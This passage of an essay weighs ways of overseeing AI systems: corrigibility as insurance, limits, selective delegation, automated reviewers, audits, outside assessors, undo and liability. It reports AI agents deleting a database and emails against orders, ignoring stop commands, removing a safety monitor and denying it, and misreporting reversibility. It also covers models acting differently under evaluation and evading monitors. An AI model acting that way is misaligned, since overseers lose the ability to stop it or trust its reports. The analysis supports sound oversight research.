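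Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

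The two laws therefore rely on different kinds of knowledge. Under the GDPR guidance, a reviewer should be able to judge the individual case, while under Article 14 the reviewer mainly needs to know about the system. The second standard is more realistic when the AI knows more, because a physician can learn that a system wasn't tested on children without being able to diagnose as well as it does. But even this may be too much to expect of one person, since few participants in the heart-sound trial said unprompted that the AI was failing.

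Article 22 of the GDPR may have a purpose that doesn't depend on what the reviewer knows. A person who has lost her benefits may want to put her case to someone who has to listen and reply, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to offer a human hearing to people who want one, but a weak reason to have a human approve decisions that nobody contests.

### Insurance against bad values

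The remaining ground is insurance against an AI having bad aims. If people keep the power to correct the AI or shut it down, they have some protection no matter how much it knows.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the document that describes the character and behaviour the company wants its AI to have, relies on this argument. Anthropic writes that an AI with good values might want to continue an action that people had told it to stop, if it was confident that the action was good for humanity. But humans can't yet check whether an AI's values and abilities are good enough to justify trusting its judgement. Until they can, Anthropic wants Claude to defer on such questions, or at least not to undermine human control. The company's reasoning compares four cases:

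| | The AI accepts correction | The AI resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Its values are good** | People lose very little | Things may go well, but only by luck |
| **Its values are bad** | People can avert the disaster | The result could be catastrophic |

The comparison can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the probability that the AI's values are bad, L the harm that people could prevent by correcting it, and c the value they lose when a good AI accepts mistaken corrections. Anthropic's table assumes that people will notice bad values in time. If they notice only with probability d, deference is worthwhile when

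$$p \times d \times L > (1-p) \times c$$

Suppose L is 1,000 times as large as c. If people always notice the problem, deference is worthwhile as long as the chance of bad values is above 0.1%. That threshold rises to about 1% if they notice one time in ten, and to about 9% if they notice one time in a hundred. So the insurance ground holds even when the AI knows much more than people do about almost everything, as long as people have some way to tell when it is going wrong.

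This knowledge is different from knowing the right diagnosis, because an engineer who knows no medicine could discover that a system had been hiding its mistakes. But discovering this may get harder as the system improves, because a system that knows more can hide things better. A wider knowledge gap also raises c, since the AI is more often right when people stop it. L grows too, because a more capable system with bad values could do more harm. Nobody knows what the net effect of these changes will be.

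OpenAI's new Model Spec contains a similar commitment at its highest level, which no developer or user can override. According to 日本時事新聞, the model must remain corrigible and must not put its own judgement above the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for it, because it may be wrong even when it is confident. It must cooperate with monitoring, correction, replacement and shutdown, and must not hide relevant information. If it disagrees, it should say so through proper channels where they exist. The August version already told the model not to make avoiding shutdown a goal, but it had no separate principle on supporting oversight.

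Neither company wants unlimited obedience. Anthropic allows Claude to refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, as a conscientious objector would, as long as it doesn't resist being stopped through lies, sabotage or escape. The company also acknowledges that a fully obedient AI would be dangerous, because its good behaviour would depend entirely on the people in charge.

Someone has to decide which human's refusal counts, which brings back Estlund's question. Anthropic gives the final say on safety to its own official decision-making processes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where developers, and then users, direct the model within boundaries the company sets. In an earlier explanation of this approach, OpenAI wrote that it values human autonomy, and that training models to follow only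 the instructions it considered good for society would mean judging morality very broadly. This reason for giving people decision rights doesn't depend on what they know. However, OpenAI also writes the rules that nobody else can change, so it can't avoid making some of these moral judgements itself.

How long human decision rights are needed as insurance depends on whether researchers learn to check an AI's values. Anthropic expects to give Claude more freedom as alignment and interpretability research improves. It acknowledges that it may already be imposing restrictions it would regret if it could verify that Claude was trustworthy, and that its whole approach may be mistaken. But good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good values if a model behaves differently when unobserved. Both companies therefore ask their models to act as though tests could have real consequences, but this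 helps only if the models comply.

The ground still looked strong in late 2026. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human oversight. The technology journalist Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so. People unable to inspect or stop that agent would have had to rely on its denial.

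The argument justifies the power to correct a system much better than the power to approve each of its proposals. If the diagnostic system has bad values, somebody needs to discover this from its behaviour across many patients and be able to switch it off or retrain it. The physician sees one recommendation for one man, and a drug chosen for a harmful aim could easily look reasonable to her. The insurance ground is a strong reason for the hospital and the developer to keep control of the system, but only a weak reason for her to withhold her signature tonight.

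## What could take the place of case-by-case approval

The hospital's rule gives the physician the right to refuse the drug, but how much control she has depends on what she knows. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over a decision. A boss with formal authority can overrule her subordinate, but if he is much better informed and wants roughly what she wants, she has good reason not to, and he then has the real authority.

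### What people expect of a signature

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate look for a project to carry out. With probability E, the boss learns what every project is worth and picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. Otherwise she depends on the subordinate, who is informed with probability e and proposes his own favourite. That project is worth αB to her on average, and α is closer to 1 the more their aims agree. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, she can expect

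$$E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

In the model, an uninformed boss rubber-stamps whatever an informed subordinate proposes. This is her best option because she would probably pick something worse herself.

Suppose B is 100, an AI system is informed 90% of the time and α is 0.9. An approver who is informed 5% of the time can expect 82. Becoming informed 15% of the time would raise that to 84, while instead removing the remaining difference in aims would raise it to 90.5. When an AI knows much more than its approver, improving its aims can therefore do more good than studying its proposals.

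The model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project benefits the boss on average. An AI whose proposals are usually excellent but occasionally ruinous might not meet that condition, and rubber-stamping its proposals would then be a mistake.

People expect human approval to serve four purposes: catching errors, expressing what the people affected want, establishing who is responsible for the outcome, and preserving the power to stop the system. An approver with only formal authority catches few errors, and approving or rejecting each proposal is a clumsy way to serve the other three purposes. A hospital or company could use a different tool for each purpose.

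### Approving goals, limits and plans

Shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do, and they don't approve its contracts. Aghion and Tirole point out that shareholders have formal authority only over specific matters, such as mergers, changes to the company's charter and the election of directors. People could supervise an AI similarly, by approving its goals and limits and letting it choose the steps. For example, the man in the emergency department could set a limit of 5% on the risk of losing his kidneys, and the system could choose any treatment within it. That limit reflects what he wants better than the physician's signature does, and he needs to know only his own priorities to set it.

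Plans fall between goals and single actions. A manager can reject a plan to rewrite the billing system without reading any code, because she knows whether the company needs a new one. But her approval covers only what the plan mentions, and it is useful only if the agent follows the plan.

Useful limits are hard to write. In Yan's experiment, people supervised an assistant for a simulated day. The assistant's consequential actions involved spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something or reading private data. The first three categories each included both actions that the day's tasks required and actions that went too far. A ban on spending would have blocked a necessary purchase, while permission to spend would have allowed the unwanted airport lounge pass. Only a ban on reading private data would have blocked nothing the user needed.

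Agents may also ignore a limit. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. She asked it to suggest what to delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction apparently dropped out of the model's working memory as it compressed the messages. The agent started deleting emails and ignored her orders to stop, so she had to run to her computer to halt it.

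SmarterArticles also reports that researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of test runs. Tests of this kind often put agents under pressure, so the figure doesn't show how often they overstep in ordinary use. But the pressure doesn't have to come from an attacker. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) based its test scenarios on 44 real cases in which agents overstepped even though their users meant no harm, and all but two of its trigger types are ordinary pressures of delegated work.

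User reports suggest that agents fail to ask when they should more often than they ask unnecessarily. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 498 reports of agents going beyond their task and 276 of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse actions without asking. Only 81 reports concerned agents that asked when they should have gone ahead. People may be more likely to report a deleted file than an unnecessary question, so the true difference could be smaller.

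Software can enforce a limit that an agent might fail to follow. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe an agent that wiped a company's live database despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The slides recommend a check outside the model that rejects forbidden requests, and separate credentials for test and live systems. In the experiments for *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents overstepped only when the forbidden action was on their list of options. A competitive goal led them to take it, and a stated payoff made this more likely. Leaving the action off the list is therefore a simple precaution.

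Enforcing the limits removed the harm agents caused by exceeding them, but agents could still misreport their own state while staying within them. A diagnostic system could likewise obey the man's 5% limit while understating the drug's risk. Whoever sets a limit therefore needs a way to measure compliance that doesn't rely on what the AI reports.

### Sending only some cases to people

As proposals multiply, reviewing every one can become impossible. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) compares the review load, which is the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs, with the reviewers' available hours. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito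 also cites evidence that patent examiners with fewer hours for each application search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

One response is to let the AI decide most cases and send people only the ones where they are likely to help. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, work out how to choose those cases. Their participants judged whether statements were true or false. Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and V(x) the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing that probability. The AI should decide alone whenever

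$$\max(x,\, 1-x) > V(x)$$

The left side is the AI's own estimate of its chance of being right. If the AI puts that chance at 95% and people who see this estimate are right 88% of the time, the AI should decide. If it puts the chance at 60% and people are right 70% of the time, people should decide. The designer needs to know how often people make mistakes at each level of the AI's confidence, but not why they make them.

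In the experiment, people did worse than the AI when it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own impressions too much. The best policy let the AI decide those cases and sent the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. A second round of the experiment tested five policies, and each came within 1.6 percentage points of its predicted accuracy.

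The participants worked with GPT-4o, a leading model of mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. The best policy would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller share than with GPT-4o, and would be hardly more accurate than full automation.

Sending some cases to people raises overall accuracy by the share of cases they receive multiplied by their advantage over the AI on those cases. If people are ten percentage points more accurate on 40% of cases, the gain is four points. If an improved AI leaves them an advantage of four points on 5% of cases, the gain falls to 0.2 points. A physician may keep a larger advantage than an online fact-checker because she can examine the patient.

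Selective delegation catches errors only if the AI is calibrated, meaning that it is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. Otherwise its confident mistakes never reach a person. Letting the AI's confidence choose the cases also gives it control over what people see, so a system could avoid scrutiny by reporting that it was sure. Some cases should therefore go to people regardless of the AI's confidence, for example because the possible harm is large or because someone needs to ask what the patient wants.

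### Automated reviewers and who approves them

Another AI can review proposed actions without getting tired, as Claude Code's automated check does, although Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* notes that some actions skip the review. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

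Naito objects that an AI reviewer also needs checking. Someone who signs because an untested reviewer found no problem is certifying work that nobody reliable has examined. If another AI checks the reviewer, someone has to check that AI too.

People can end this regress by testing the reviewer on cases they already know the answer to, as Anthropic did when it measured how many dangerous commands its reviewer blocked. The human then approves the reviewer once, and again whenever someone changes it, instead of approving each action. She needs to know how often it misses this particular agent's errors and how often it blocks good work. Naito's objection remains strong where nobody can establish the right answers, because then nobody can measure the reviewer's errors.

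Having a second AI review an agent's actions helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one widely used set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Newer models may differ, but buying the agent and its reviewer from separate developers doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

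Suppose two reviewers each miss 11% of dangerous actions. If their errors are unrelated, 1.2% of dangerous actions get past both. If the second misses half of the actions the first misses, 5.5% get past both. A company should therefore choose the second reviewer by how well it catches the first one's mistakes rather than by its overall score.

An automated reviewer can catch errors and stop individual actions, but it can't decide what people want or take responsibility. Whoever chose and tested the reviewer remains responsible.

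### Auditing a sample

An audit checks a random sample of decisions after the AI has made them. Auditors can spend much longer on each case than an approver with a queue, and can wait for evidence such as lab results.

If a system fails at a rate p, the chance that n random cases contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. An audit that finds none rules out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate still possible is therefore

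$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, auditors need to check about 3,000 cases and find no failures. At half an hour each, this is about nine months of work for one person. The same 3,000 checks are enough whether the system makes a hundred thousand decisions a year or a hundred million.

This assumes that auditors notice every failure in the sample. If they notice only a share c of failures, they need about 3/(pc) clean checks. The table uses the catch rates of Anthropic's automated reviewer and of the human testers in the same experiment.

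| Failure rate to rule out | Auditors catch every failure | They catch 89% | They catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 340 | 2,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,400 | 22,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3.4 million | 22 million |

Auditors also have to know what share of errors they catch, which they can measure by planting errors. If they wrongly think they catch every error, 3,000 checks that find nothing will seem to rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000. If they actually catch 13.6% of errors, those checks rule out only rates above about 7 in 1,000.

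Audits work well for finding common errors but poorly for ruling out rare catastrophes. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a year, and a single failure of a certain kind would destroy the company. To keep the yearly risk below 1%, the failure rate has to be below 1 in 100 million. Showing this would take 300 million perfect checks, which is every action the agents take in 300 years. The company would also change the model many times in that period, and each change would weaken the evidence from earlier checks.

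The arithmetic also fails if the AI behaves differently in the cases that people examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the lab's work with OpenAI showed how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A model that recognises staged tests could pass 3,000 of them and still fail in 1 of every 100 real cases. Auditors can avoid this by choosing completed work at random, so that the model can't know in advance what they will examine. But random selection doesn't help against a model that behaves well until it meets a rare opportunity, because past cases may not contain one.

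An audit provides evidence about who should answer for a failure. It can't undo the failure, and it prevents the next one only if somebody with the power to change or stop the system acts on the result.

### Assessors from outside

Developers know more about their systems than hospitals, regulators or the public do, and they have a stake in the results of an audit. Outside assessors can reduce both problems if they have enough access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. By then, the model may already have caused harm inside the company, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

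Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wrote that it wanted to close the gap between what it and evaluators understand about its systems. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

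METR had already been working inside Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

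According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. A UK parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

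Readers of such a report are like Goldman's novice, who can't check the argument and has to assess the expert. METR has a public record, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for these assessments, although companies supply access and free use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this isn't enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. The last objection seems the strongest, because the bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares METR's assessors have a government's authority.

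OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Their tasks are narrower:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
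- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on the company's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, to see how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

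Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that there are no standards yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

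These restrictions matter because assessors can look only for problems they think of, and employees could tell them about others. Even so, people who spend months with training records are better placed to detect bad aims than a physician reviewing one recommendation. But the assessors cannot stop a system. They can publish what the terms allow, and someone else has to act on it.

### Undoing, waiting and paying

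Someone who can undo an action only has to recognise a bad result, which usually takes less knowledge than an approver needs to recognise a bad proposal. A user who can't read a script can still see that his photographs have disappeared and restore them from a backup. Being able to undo actions also lets people discover what they want by trying things.

People should confirm that they can reverse an action without relying on the agent. In the UT Austin example, the agent wiped the database and then wrongly said that nobody could restore it. It could as easily have called a permanent deletion reversible. The people in charge therefore need backups that the agent can't touch, and they need to test restoring from them before anything goes wrong. Reversal also fails when nobody notices the harm in time, or when the effects spread beyond the company's control, as they do when a secret is published.

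A delay can make an action temporarily reversible. For example, a bank could hold an AI agent's large transfers for a day and let the account holder cancel them. The delay helps only if new evidence arrives or someone uses the time to review the action. Naito proposes a different use of delay, making submitters wait once reviewers have as much work as they can handle. In simulations with assumed growth rates, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone.

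Liability assigns responsibility more directly than a signature does. If the developer or the hospital has to pay for harm, it has a reason to test the system, limit it and hire a good reviewer, and the law doesn't have to specify how. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Proving a defect can still be hard when the system has more medical knowledge than anyone in court.

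The economist Steven Shavell described another weakness of liability in 1986, the "judgment-proof problem". Someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it. A company worth $1 billion that risks causing $100 billion of damage can lose at most 1% of that amount. Compulsory insurance can help with moderate losses, but compensation is impossible after a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. Liability therefore works worst for the rare disasters that audits can't rule out.

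### Which actions still need an individual yes

None of these tools does all four jobs.

| Tool | Catches errors | Expresses what people want | Fixes responsibility | Keeps the power to stop | What people must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving goals, limits and plans | A few, in the plan | Yes | Partly | If software enforces the limits | Their own priorities |
| Sending selected cases to people | Where the AI is unsure | If the case turns on it | Partly | For those cases | Where people beat the AI |
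| Automated reviewers | Yes, unless they share the agent's mistakes | No | No | For actions they recognise as bad | The reviewer's error rates |
| Sample audits | Common ones, afterwards | No | They supply evidence | No | The right answer, eventually |
| Outside assessors | Faults in the system as a whole | No | They supply evidence | No | Whether the assessors are competent, independent and well informed |
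| Undoing and delay | No, but they limit the damage | People can change their minds | No | Yes, for a time | What a bad result looks like |
| Liability | Indirectly | No | Yes | No | Who caused the harm |

Most of the tools are weakest against actions that nobody can undo. An audit finds a permanent deletion too late, and a limit may not have foreseen it. This is the main case for keeping individual approval for irreversible actions. Such approval is worthwhile under the same condition as deferring in the off-switch game, with the cost of the review added:

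$$p\,c\,L > (1-p)\,f\,D + r$$

Here p is the probability that the action is bad, c and f are the approver's catch rate and false alarm rate, L is the harm a bad action would do, D is the loss from refusing a good one, and r is the burden of the review.

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is bad, and an approver catches half of the bad ones and refuses 3% of the good ones. If refusing a good action counts as 1 unit of harm and each review counts as 0.1, approving actions individually is worthwhile only when a bad action would do more than about 260 units of harm. If the approver catches only 13.6% of bad actions, the threshold rises to about 960. Overwriting a file that has a backup falls far below both thresholds, but deleting a company's only records may well exceed them.

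Approvers will probably also do better if they receive fewer requests, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught more of the dangerous commands early in a session than late. An approver with three requests a week can order a test, run a second system or ask the person affected, none of which she could do for 300. These checks matter most when she knows less than the AI.

Someone other than the agent has to decide which actions count as irreversible, or the agent could avoid review by calling a deletion temporary. The UT Austin slides also recommend tying each approval to the exact action the agent has prepared, so approval to delete one test table doesn't permit the agent to delete the live database.

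Refusing a drug can also cause irreversible harm. This one may permanently damage the man's kidneys, but he may die of histoplasmosis without it, so requiring a signature isn't automatically the cautious choice. The hospital could still require individual approval here but change what it asks each person to do. The man would decide whether to accept the risk to his kidneys. The physician would confirm that the samples are his and add any information the system lacks. If neither found a reason to stop, the pharmacy would release the drug, even if the physician still suspected pneumonia.
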